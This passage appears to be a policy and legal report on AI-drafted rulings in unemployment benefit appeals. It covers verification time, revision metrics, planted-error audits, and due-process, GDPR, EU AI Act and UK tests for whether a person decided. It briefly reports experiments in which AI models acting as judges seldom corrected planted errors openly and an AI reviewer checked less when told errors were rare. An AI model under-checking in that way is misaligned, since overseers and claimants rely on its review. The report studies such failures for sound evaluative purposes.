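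The students reported their own times. None of them had to sign a ruling on someone's benefits, so they may have checked less carefully than a referee should. They missed 11 hallucinations in the work they submitted with o1-preview and 3 in the work they submitted with Vincent AI.

A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota shows that a short review can make a draft worse. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that, among about 100 law students, those who used AI to synthesize legal sources finished faster and did 50 to 70 percent better. In the last stage, everyone used AI to revise a memo they had written without it. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse.

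The students had 20 minutes for the revision and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*. This time limit is within the 10 to 30 minutes Nevada expects a review to take. But the students were revising their own memos, so the result is more relevant to a referee who asks AI to improve a finished ruling than to one who checks an AI draft.

The Home Office's asylum pilot is closer to benefit work. Officials saved 23 minutes on each transcript, but that figure excludes the time specialists spent reading every summary first. A full calculation would include that time in R.

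### Drafted replies to patients

Hospitals have tested software that drafts replies to patients' messages for doctors to edit or replace, and have timed the doctors by computer. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) covers 10,679 replies by 122 physicians in San Diego, 52 of whom had volunteered to use the drafts. With the tool, the time before starting a reply rose by 21.8 percent. The time spent replying did not change significantly, and the length of replies increased by 17.9 percent.

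A Dutch hospital had a similar result. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, analyzed 919 replies by 100 clinicians, who could choose the draft or a blank page each time:

| Median time in seconds | Blank page | Draft, at least 10 percent kept | Draft, less than 10 percent kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before the reply | 34 | 53 | 54 |
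| Writing the reply | 88 | 74 | 100 |
| Total | 157 | 153 | 171 |

Useful drafts saved writing time, but the extra reading took up the time saved. Clinicians who threw away most of a draft (last column) took longer than those who started with a blank page, which resembles the repair term in the formula. The differences in total time were small enough to be due to chance, and clinicians may have chosen the blank page for different kinds of messages.

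*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found that the drafts did not consistently save time, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

These replies were only a few dozen words long, so there was little writing time to save. They are a good comparison for a 10-minute appeal but not for a three-hour ruling. The models were from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones would produce fewer drafts that clinicians throw away, but clinicians would still have to read both the message and the draft.

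### Programmers who felt faster

Nevada's time savings are officials' estimates, and a trial with programmers shows how wrong such estimates can be. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, run by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or prohibited for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use it.

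The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. That equals about 11 percent of the time the tasks would have taken without AI, so reviewing alone probably does not explain the whole slowdown. Developers also spent time writing requests and waiting for answers. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew better, and the same could be true for a referee who leaves a hearing with the ruling already worked out.

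The 2025 result is a poor guide to current tools. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers. AI cut working time by an estimated 18 percent for the ten who had been in the first trial and by 4 percent for the 47 new recruits. Both margins of error include zero, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason.

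The second trial also offers some support for the point about case mix. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimated a 6 percent gain overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. Referees might likewise be able to pick out the appeals worth sending to a drafting tool, even if they misjudge how much time it saves them.

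AI can also help one person produce more while creating work for someone else. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data from 22,000 developers who kept producing more with AI, while review time and bugs grew several times faster. In an appeals office, referees might similarly issue more rulings but leave the Board of Review more mistakes to correct. An agency should therefore count the Board's time as well as the referees'.

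### Does checking cancel the gain?

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that checking often leaves lawyers with a negligible gain from AI. Austin (2026), in a blog post of the same name, gives Yuvaraj's formula as net value equals efficiency gains minus verification costs. Yuvaraj reasons that a model cannot distinguish its true statements from its false ones and lawyers cannot see how it produced them, yet lawyers must stand by every word, so the more work they give to AI, the more they have to check.

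In a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis, which is fair. Under his formula, the gain is negligible only if checking time grows nearly as fast as the writing time saved. On Nevada's figures it would not, since a ruling that takes three hours to write needs at most 30 minutes of review. His hypothesis is much closer to right if the official also has to read 24,000 words of testimony.

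*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long checking takes. It argues that lawyers already check their juniors' work, that people make mistakes too, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting with a blank page. A lawyer with more than 30 years in practice replied in the comments that checking an AI's research can be slower, because the checker may search for a long time before concluding that a case does not exist. He added that the checker has to look for what the AI left out.

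The student trials support Slaw on speed, since AI saved time even after the students did whatever checking they chose to do. The trials do not settle the dispute, because Yuvaraj's argument is about the much more thorough checking that professional duties require.

Source links and highlighting can make checking faster by directing the reader to the relevant text. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints to analyze. AI highlighting cut their time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while one-sentence AI summaries made no difference. Students who got both were faster than those with no help, but slower than those with highlighting alone.

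Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that timed two specialists as they checked AI summaries of complaints. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the model cut the time per document from 148 to 83 seconds. Highlighting words that appeared in both the summary and the document did not help. The complaints were far shorter than most benefit files. A reviewer who reads only the highlighted text could also miss an exhibit the model ignored.

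A more accurate model would produce fewer drafts that need repair. If the share of bad drafts fell from 10 percent to 1 percent, referees would save another 16 minutes on average on a three-hour appeal, but less than one minute on a 10-minute appeal. They would still lose time on short appeals unless they also reviewed the drafts faster.

Better models would do more to reduce mistakes. If 10 drafts in 1,000 were wrong, a reviewer who caught 70 percent of them would sign 3 wrong rulings. Reviewers might become less alert as errors became rare, but even one who caught none would sign 10, compared with 30 in the earlier example. An agency might then be tempted to shorten the review, which would save time and probably still result in fewer wrong rulings, but the referee would do less of the deciding.

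AI drafting could save the most writing time on long appeals, but these also have the most evidence to check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) suggests that lawyers who find checking too much work can divide a task and use AI only for the parts they can verify. It also lists the option of verifying everything, even by redoing the work, which would cancel out any time saved.

For Boyle's appeal, the tool could write the procedural history, the list of exhibits and the section on appeal rights, which a referee can check against the file in a few minutes. The referee would write the findings about the phone call. This would save less time than a complete draft, but the referee would not have to reread the whole transcript to check whether the tool had missed the supervisor's concession.

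## Measuring how much adjudicators change AI drafts

An agency that keeps each AI draft can compare it with the signed ruling and count the changes. The count is hard to interpret, because a referee may leave a draft alone after careful study or after a glance. If referees never spoil a correct draft, the arithmetic is:

share of drafts corrected = share of drafts that are wrong × share of errors caught

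Suppose two offices each correct 7 percent of their drafts. In the first, 10 percent of drafts are wrong and referees catch 70 percent of the errors, leaving 3 percent of signed rulings wrong. In the second, 20 percent of drafts are wrong and referees catch 35 percent of the errors, leaving 13 percent of signed rulings wrong. To find out which office it resembles, an agency has to measure what share of its drafts are wrong or what share of the errors its referees catch.

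### Five measures

| Measure | What the agency counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized edit distance | Words changed, relative to the length of the text | Whether the changes matter |
| Outcomes changed | Rulings that depart from the tool's recommendation | A right outcome with wrong reasons |
| Findings and reasons changed | Edits that alter a fact, a credibility finding or a legal reason | Errors that the referee left in |
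| Time in the document | Minutes between opening the draft and signing it | Reading done elsewhere, and breaks with the file open |
| Reversals on further appeal | Rulings that a board or court overturns | Wrong rulings that nobody appeals |

Edit distance is the easiest to automate:

normalized edit distance = (words inserted + deleted + replaced) ÷ words in the longer text

The top line is the smallest number of changes that turns the draft into the ruling. Identical texts score 0, and a complete replacement scores 1. Here is the formula applied to an invented passage about Teresa Boyle, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

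| Version | Text | Boyle | Distance from draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The claimant telephoned her supervisor before taking three days off. She had no written approval. Under the misconduct statute, she is disqualified from receiving benefits. | Loses | 0 |
| Stylistic rewrite | Before her three-day absence, the claimant called her supervisor by phone. Nobody approved the leave in writing. The law on misconduct therefore bars her from benefits. | Loses | 22 ÷ 26 = 0.85 |
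| One added word | The draft's text, but ending "she is **not** disqualified from receiving benefits." | Wins | 1 ÷ 26 = 0.04 |

In a full ruling of 1,000 words, the added "not" would score 0.001. Most real reversals score higher, because a careful referee who reversed the outcome would also rewrite the reasons. But one word can also change a finding, such as whether Boyle knew about the written-approval rule, and an agency that examines only high-scoring files would miss that change.

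Edit distance is more useful as a measure of effort. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) proposes a version that can count a change to a longer stretch of text as one operation, and reports that it tracked editing time better than traditional measures. Effort may also depend on how polished a draft looks. In an experiment in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors who did not know the source of an abstract changed about 63 fewer characters when AI had written it. Adjudicators might likewise edit a fluent draft lightly whether or not it is right.

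An agency therefore also needs to count substantive revisions, meaning edits that change the outcome, a finding of fact, a credibility finding or a legal reason. People have to sort the edits, and they will not always agree. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, had eight coders classify clinicians' edits to AI notes. The coders' agreement was moderate, at 0.57 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

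The time a referee spends in the document is most useful for flagging rulings that probably nobody has checked, such as a ten-page one the referee signed 40 seconds after opening it.

Reversals depend on who appeals and who reviews the decision. Because Nevada's Board of Review must hear the hotel's appeal if it loses but may decline to hear Boyle's, reversals would tend to undercount errors against claimants. Glaze and colleagues point out that some Social Security reviewers send decisions back more often than others. The agency's appeals staff ran focused reviews of how individual judges evaluated evidence and applied policy. They found that nearly all errors were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts that usually produced an acceptable result. A similar review could examine how an individual referee handles AI drafts.

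### Telling good drafts from careless review

Staff can measure the catch rate directly with **planted errors**, by putting known mistakes into drafts and counting how many the referees correct. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment of this kind by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent and 20 percent correctly. These gaps combine the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones, so a full test would also include mammograms with no suggestion.

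**Correction rates on right and wrong drafts** show whether referees can tell the two apart. Suppose one referee changes 70 percent of wrong drafts and 2 percent of right ones, while another changes 7 percent of both. If a tenth of the drafts are wrong, the first referee changes 8.8 percent overall and the second 7 percent. These totals are close, even though the second referee's edits are unrelated to whether a draft is wrong. To compare correction rates on real drafts, an agency needs experienced referees to judge which drafts were wrong without seeing what the original referee did.

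Blind parallel decisions measure how much a draft influences the referee who reads it. A second referee decides the same appeal from the recording and exhibits, without seeing the draft. If 80 percent of these second referees reach the draft's outcome, compared with 95 percent of those who read it, the draft changed the result in at least 15 of every 100 appeals. Some of those changes may have been improvements, so a panel should examine the appeals on which the referees differ.

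The agency also needs to know how often two referees disagree when neither has an AI draft. Lawyers' assessments of the quality of rulings vary a good deal. In the Pakistani trial by Mehmood and colleagues, two experienced lawyers comparing pairs of rulings agreed on the better one 73 percent of the time.

Medical researchers have made similar comparisons. According to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, a Dartmouth University team used 146,000 patient messages to compare AI replies with what doctors had written. The AI replies often lacked follow-up questions, an omission that someone polishing a fluent draft could easily miss.

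A human baseline can also make a tool look better. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports 6 omissions in 50 AI drafts. Six physicians had written 36 notes on the same cases by hand, and 21 of those notes left out the same item.

**Random assignment to a draft or no draft** measures the tool's effect on denials and quality scores across the whole caseload, but it takes many appeals. An agency would need about 1,500 appeals in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in denials from 60 to 65 percent. The Home Office's asylum pilot had a comparison group, but the Home Office chose the units for their availability and did not report assigning officials at random.

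### A planted-error audit with numbers

Suppose an agency takes 600 closed appeals for which experienced referees have confirmed that the AI draft is correct. Staff plant one error in each of 60 drafts and leave the other 540 unchanged. Referees who did not hear the cases then review all 600 drafts, with access to the recordings and exhibits.

Using fewer clean drafts would save time, but if every third draft contained an error, referees would soon become more alert than usual. A test in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests how much expectations can affect checking. When the researchers told an AI reviewer that 3 percent of drafts were wrong, although the true share was 30 percent, it looked up about seven fewer figures. In another part of the test, it caught 48 percent of defective drafts with three lookups and all of them with nine. People may respond differently, but an audit should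 keep errors about as rare as they are in normal work.

The invented results are:

| Type of error | Planted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive evidence left out, such as a telephone log | 20 | 8 |
| Finding changed, such as "knew" for "did not know" | 20 | 16 |
| Wrong or outdated law | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 60 | 42 |

The catch rate is 42 ÷ 60, or 70 percent. Its 95 percent margin of error is:

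1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 60) = 0.116

The true rate is therefore probably between 58 and 82 percent. To narrow the margin to 5 points, the agency would have to plant about 323 errors. The figure for omissions alone, 40 percent, has a margin of about 21 points. These margins would be wider if a few unusually careful or careless referees reviewed most of the drafts.

The audit should include omissions, even though they are harder to plant convincingly. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI reviewers on them. The best single system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but the agency could do so with the 540 clean drafts.

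Staff also have to decide what counts as a correction. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), AI models playing judges adopted a planted error in only 2.9 percent of 3,832 simulated rulings. But they openly corrected it just 9 percent of the time under ordinary instructions, and 25 percent when the instructions stated their duty to do so. A referee could delete a false sentence about Boyle's phone call without adding the true finding, and the ruling would still lack the fact that decides her case. The audit should record whether the referee removed the error and whether they added the correct fact.

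The agency can use the catch rate to estimate how many errors remain in signed rulings. If referees correct 7 percent of live drafts and catch 70 percent of errors, about 10 percent of the drafts were wrong and 3 percent of the signed rulings are still wrong. Given the margin of error, that last figure could be between about 1.5 and 5 percent. These estimates assume that planted errors are as easy to find as real ones and that every correction was justified.

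### Planting errors in live cases

An audit of live appeals would be more realistic, because referees would remember the hearing and have their normal workload. But if her referee missed the planted error, Boyle could lose her benefits because of a sentence the agency knew was false.

Closed cases are a better choice than open ones, even though referees who know they are in an audit may check more carefully than usual. In open cases, the agency could hold each tested ruling until a second person had removed the error, but that safeguard could fail, and the hold would delay payment to people who have already waited months. The false sentence might also have influenced how the referee weighed the other evidence, and deleting it would not undo that.

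Referees should know that audits happen and that the agency will use the results to improve the tool and the review procedure. The results would be a poor basis for discipline, because 60 errors divided among 15 referees is four each, far too few to rate anyone.

In live cases, an agency can look for existing errors. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes a newsroom where an editor checked scripts after journalists had accepted them. The editor found 15 major errors, 11 of which the AI tool had introduced. In an appeals office, a second referee could check a random sample of rulings before the agency issues them, in time to correct any errors for those claimants.

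### Nevada's success rate

The Nevada Independent reported that state workers judge whether Nevada's tool meets its 90 percent requirement, but the department has not explained whether they form their own view before reading the tool's decision. If they read it first, its conclusion could influence them as it might influence a referee. With a tool that is wrong in 20 percent of appeals and workers who notice half of the errors, the measured success rate would be:

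1 − (0.20 × 0.50) = 0.90

A tool that gets one appeal in five wrong could therefore meet the requirement. The measured rate could also be too low if workers reject defensible outcomes they would not have chosen themselves.

One advantage of testing on old appeals is that a referee has already decided each of them without the tool. But if the earlier appeals the tool searches still include the ruling in the test case, the tool can find the answer there, which it could not do for a new appeal. The department has not reported whether it removed those rulings before testing.

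A stronger test would have two referees decide each appeal from the record alone, then compare their outcomes and reasons with the draft's. The number of appeals also matters, because a score of 90 out of 100 has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true rate could be as low as 84 percent.

### Federal quality scores

States already have to examine a sample of their signed appeal decisions. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's handbook, a state scores 20 random cases each quarter, or 40 if it decides more than 40,000 appeals a year. The evaluator listens to the hearing, examines the exhibits, reads the decision and marks the 31 criteria, which are worth up to 192 points:

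percentage score = points earned × 100 ÷ (192 − points for criteria that did not apply)

A case needs a score of 85 percent to pass. At least 80 percent of a state's sampled cases must pass, according to *Benefits Timeliness and Quality (BTQ) Review System*. Once a year, appeals experts from several states rescore some of the cases.

Listening to the recording is a strength of the evaluation. If a transcript had lost the "not" from Boyle's testimony that nobody told her about written approval, the evaluator would still hear it. The ruling's false finding would fail two criteria worth 9 points each, one requiring findings to reflect the testimony and the other requiring them to rest on substantial evidence. But if the ruling and hearing were otherwise perfect, the case would still earn 174 of 192 points, or 91 percent, and pass. The Department treats accurate findings as critical to a fair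 hearing, so low marks on these two criteria should concern managers, but they do not automatically fail the case.

The written decision accounts for only 45 of the 192 points, and the rest cover the conduct of the hearing. Of those 45, 12 are for a clear statement of the issue, good organization and plain language, all of which language models produce easily. A state's scores could rise after it adopts a drafting tool even if its rulings are no more accurate.

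The scores are also a weak check on who should have won. To score the reasoning, evaluators check whether the reasons follow logically from the findings, and according to the handbook they should not second-guess the outcome. A well-argued draft that led the referee to believe the wrong witness could therefore receive the highest score.

The handbook does not list earlier drafts among the documents for the case file, so evaluators cannot separate the referee's work from the tool's. A state could add the AI draft to the file and have evaluators open it only after scoring the case. They could then note which errors the referee corrected, missed or introduced. A state with the smaller sample would get 80 comparisons a year with little extra work.

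### Published revision rates

No benefit agency or tribunal appears to have published how often its adjudicators change AI drafts, or by how much. Nevada's department should be able to count disagreements between its referees and the AI once it issues rulings from AI drafts, because it plans to investigate them. The most informative count would separate denials that referees changed to approvals from approvals they changed to denials, because a single total would not show whether referees corrected far fewer wrongful denials than wrongful approvals.

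The evaluations that courts and agencies have published do not measure how much adjudicators change AI drafts. The Home Office reported how many asylum summaries its specialists removed, but its tool does not draft decisions. In the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), 22 volunteer judges used AI assistants to revise and translate text and check citations. The court's *AI Pilot Project Summary of Results* explains that the assistants were not authorized to draft judgments, so the judges had no AI drafts to revise.

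Mehmood and colleagues analyzed rulings by Pakistani judges, using software that detects AI-written text. Judges with the assistant had more such text in their later rulings than judges without it. That suggests AI text reached the rulings, but it doesn't show how much the judges had changed it first.

Hospital researchers have published far more, mostly about software that drafts a note from a recorded appointment. Guo and colleagues examined 200 notes by 73 clinicians and found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, which they grouped into 713 passages. Most of the editing concerned medical content. Tests and orders were involved in 40 percent of the passages, symptoms in 30 percent and medication in 27 percent, while changes to terminology and style were much less common. But the researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study could not measure how often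 clinicians accept a draft unchanged.

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) gives some indication of how much clinicians change AI drafts. It classed 175 of 207 clinicians as moderate editors, who left 5.5 percent of sections unchanged, and 28 as heavy editors, who left 1.7 percent unchanged. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) covered a larger set of 62,811 sections, in which clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences (about 3.4 per section), replaced 52,542 (about 0.8) and added 165,939 (about 2.6). The count excludes sections with no final text, so it may miss drafts that clinicians discarded.

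Heavy editing does not always improve a text. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) searched for 251 stigmatizing terms and found at least one in about 21 percent of AI-drafted sections. The share was higher after editing because clinicians added such terms more often than they removed them. A referee could likewise add "self-serving" to a neutral account of Boyle's testimony, and an agency that only counted edits would treat the change as evidence of careful review.

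Surveys are weaker evidence because people report their own diligence. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41 percent of 141 British family doctors who used ambient AI tools said they corrected nearly all the notes, while 16 percent said they corrected a tenth or fewer. These answers don't show how many errors remained.

Clinicians use drafted replies to patients much less. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed computer logs for 75 health professionals in New York and found a utilization rate of 19.4 percent. Use rose from 12 to 20 percent after staff refined the model's instructions. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that use was low and that clinicians almost always needed to edit the drafts they did use.

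Despite these low rates, referees might keep most draft rulings, because a referee who discards one has to write a whole ruling rather than the few sentences of a doctor's reply.

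## Legal tests for whether a person made the decision

Revision rates show how referees treat drafts in general, but a claimant who loses wants to know whether a person decided her case. The legal test for this differs by jurisdiction. US courts focus on the hearing and the reasons given for the decision. Under EU data protection law, the main question is how strongly an automated output influences the result, and under Australian law it is whether an official reached a conclusion at all.

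Three invented referees show where the tests differ. Each holds the same hearing in Teresa Boyle's appeal and signs almost the same ruling for the hotel. Alvarez decides at the end of the hearing that the telephone log proves there was a call but not that there was an approval, and then has the tool write the ruling. Brandt waits for the tool's draft, which recommends ruling for the hotel, checks it against the recording and exhibits, corrects two findings and signs. Cole gets the same draft as Brandt, but after dozens of other hearings, no longer remembers this one, and signs after reading only the draft.

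### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution requires due process of law before the government takes away a person's property, and courts apply this to benefits that people are legally entitled to. In the leading case, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the government had ended families' welfare payments. The Supreme Court required notice of the reasons and a hearing at which recipients could confront witnesses and address the decision maker in person.

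*Goldberg* also requires an impartial decision maker, although earlier involvement in the case is not always disqualifying. The conclusion must rest only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing. To show that it does, the decision maker should state the reasons and the evidence used, but does not have to write a full opinion or formal findings.

The Constitution therefore requires much less text than a drafting tool produces. Two sentences from Alvarez about the log and the attendance policy might satisfy *Goldberg*, though not the Department of Labor's standards for a written decision. Several polished pages signed by Cole might not satisfy *Goldberg*, because Cole took the conclusion from the draft. Attending the hearing does not cure this, and the *Morgan* cases also require an official to consider the evidence.

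Alvarez has a smaller problem if the tool adds a ground that Alvarez did not rely on, such as Boyle's January warning, because the stated reasons would not show what the decision rested on. Brandt meets the test as long as the recording and exhibits support the conclusion Brandt adopts. But if the draft contains a fact from another worker's appeal and Brandt misses it, the ruling relies on evidence that Boyle had no chance to dispute.

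Courts decide how much procedure a claimant gets by weighing three factors from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): the claimant's interest; the risk of a wrong decision and the value of further safeguards; and the government's interest, including cost. George Eldridge wanted a hearing before Social Security stopped his disability benefits. The government argued that these benefits, unlike welfare, are not based on financial need, and that disability cases depend mainly on medical evidence rather than on witnesses' credibility. The Court held that he was not entitled to a hearing before the payments stopped.

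Unemployment insurance partly resembles both programs. It is not based on financial need, but Boyle's appeal depends on credibility, so the argument for close human attention is stronger in her case than in one about whether a form arrived late.

In his column for The Nevada Independent, Driscoll applied the *Mathews* test to the state's tool and wrote that it is hard to name a higher private interest outside criminal cases. That claim is too strong, since the Court in *Mathews* gave disability benefits less weight than welfare. His argument about the risk of error is stronger, but a court would also want to know how often referees err without the tool.

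The test can also be used to judge a particular safeguard. Suppose referees replay ten minutes of testimony in each of 1,000 appeals and so correct 20 wrong rulings. The replays take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours per corrected ruling. That seems modest when a wrong ruling can cost someone months of benefits.

Both cases predate language models by decades, so we can only infer how a court would apply them to an AI-drafted ruling. State legislation could settle the point more directly, but Senator Neal's next bill must wait for the 2027 session. New York passed an act on automated decision-making by state agencies in 2024, but it does not bind Nevada. Nevada's existing unemployment law requires the referee to develop the facts and decide on the record, so Driscoll's statement that no statute or regulation protects claimants from the state's tool is at most true of rules written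 for AI.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, set out three conditions for this right to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

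A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted the factors in her score and argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

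The CJEU reasoned that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not have the information.

If Boyle lived in an EU country, Article 22 would probably not cover Alvarez's ruling, because Alvarez chose the outcome before the tool produced anything. Cole's ruling is the most likely to fall under Article 22, since the draft alone determined the result. Brandt's is harder to classify, because a referee who follows 97 percent of drafts might be drawing strongly on them, or might be checking the output of a tool that is usually right.

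The evidence in the SCHUFA case described what banks generally do with a low score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website for legal scholars, notes that the CJEU took this description from the German court. In a dispute over a drafting tool, the agency's overall acceptance rate could be used in the same way, and a careful referee's rulings could be doubted because of colleagues like Cole. The share of wrong drafts that referees correct would be fairer evidence.

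The SCHUFA judgment plausibly extends to recommended rulings, though this is not settled. The CJEU relied partly on the broad meaning of "decision" and on the purpose of protecting people from the risks of automated processing. An agency could object that the judgment depended on having three parties, since a claimant knows whom to ask for an explanation when one agency runs the tool and issues the ruling. But an agency that buys a tool may know as little about the supplier's model as a bank knows about a credit score.

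If the law finds that no person made the decision, the decision is prohibited unless a contract makes it necessary, the person affected explicitly consents or legislation authorizes it. A benefit agency would most likely need legislation. That law would have to let claimants obtain human intervention, give their views and challenge the decision. Claimants could also demand meaningful information about the logic involved.

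### Public benefits under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies a tool by its intended purpose, regardless of how an individual referee uses it. High-risk systems are legal but carry extra duties for suppliers and users. Evaluating whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits is a high-risk use, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58* includes support for people who lose their jobs among those benefits. The Act separately lists AI that helps judicial authorities apply the law to facts, so a tool used in a benefit appeal heard by a court could fall into that category instead.

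An exception covers systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence the outcome. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, the online text of the rule, a tool can qualify if it is meant to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. A tool on the high-risk list that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means automatically evaluating aspects of a person, such as reliability or behavior, and a tool that drafts an assessment of whether Boyle willfully broke a rule arguably does this.

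The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, shows where the line falls for benefits:

| What the tool does | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends to an official whether to grant unemployment benefits | High-risk | It evaluates eligibility and proposes the result |
| Answers an official's legal questions about one person's application | High-risk | The answers materially influence the decision |
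| Answers factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt | It evaluates nothing, and the official must review the information |
| Summarizes medical reports | Exempt | The official must review the relevant information in the reports |
| Transcribes and summarizes an interview | Exempt | The official was present and can check the summary |

Brandt and Cole therefore use the same high-risk tool, although only Brandt checks the record. A supplier cannot avoid the high-risk label just by requiring a person to be involved, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

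Alvarez's tool may be exempt from the high-risk classification. The closest comparison is a hiring example in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). Software that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications set by a recruiter is exempt, but software that generates the qualifications is high-risk. By analogy, a tool that turns Alvarez's findings into prose performs a narrow task. If Alvarez types only "rule for the hotel" and the tool selects the findings, the exemption is much harder to defend.

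The exemption for summaries is the weakest part of this scheme because it assumes that officials will go back to the reports. Skipping the reports is the easiest way to save time, and doing so does not change the classification.

These examples are still provisional. The Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

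Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for these uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then are covered only if they are substantially modified later, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An agency that installs a recommending tool in November 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged could therefore use it for about two years and nine months before the duties apply, although Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout.

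### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions took full effect on February 5, 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

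The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. Cole had that opportunity and would pass this test. Parliament used different words for everyone else, so other agencies should not assume that the power to reject a draft is enough.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, goes into more detail in draft guidance. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) states that the reviewer should:

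- assess the decision while it can still change
- have the authority and discretion to alter it
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors

Reviewers should do this in every case, since spot checks leave some decisions with no human involvement. The organization should record what each reviewer did.

Alvarez and Brandt would meet these criteria if they had suitable training. Cole had the authority to change the draft but did not consider the data behind it, so the ruling would probably count as solely automated. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the regulator took a similar view that year of reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The regulator also wanted reviewers to be confident that they could override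 the system without penalty. Nevada's investigations of disagreements could undermine that confidence.

United Kingdom law allows some solely automated rulings, but the agency must tell the claimant about the ruling and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter for decisions based even partly on health data, which generally need a legal basis and a substantial public interest if the person has not explicitly consented. Almost every disability claim would come under the stricter rules, and Boyle's appeal might too, because her reason for missing work was her father's operation.

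The test could still change. The ICO was consulting on the guidance, which will inform a statutory code of practice. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define whether particular arrangements have meaningful human involvement. A regulation that accepted any signature as meaningful involvement would protect Cole's ruling even if Cole had read nothing. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organizations implement the current test inconsistently.

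### Australia's requirement of a mental process

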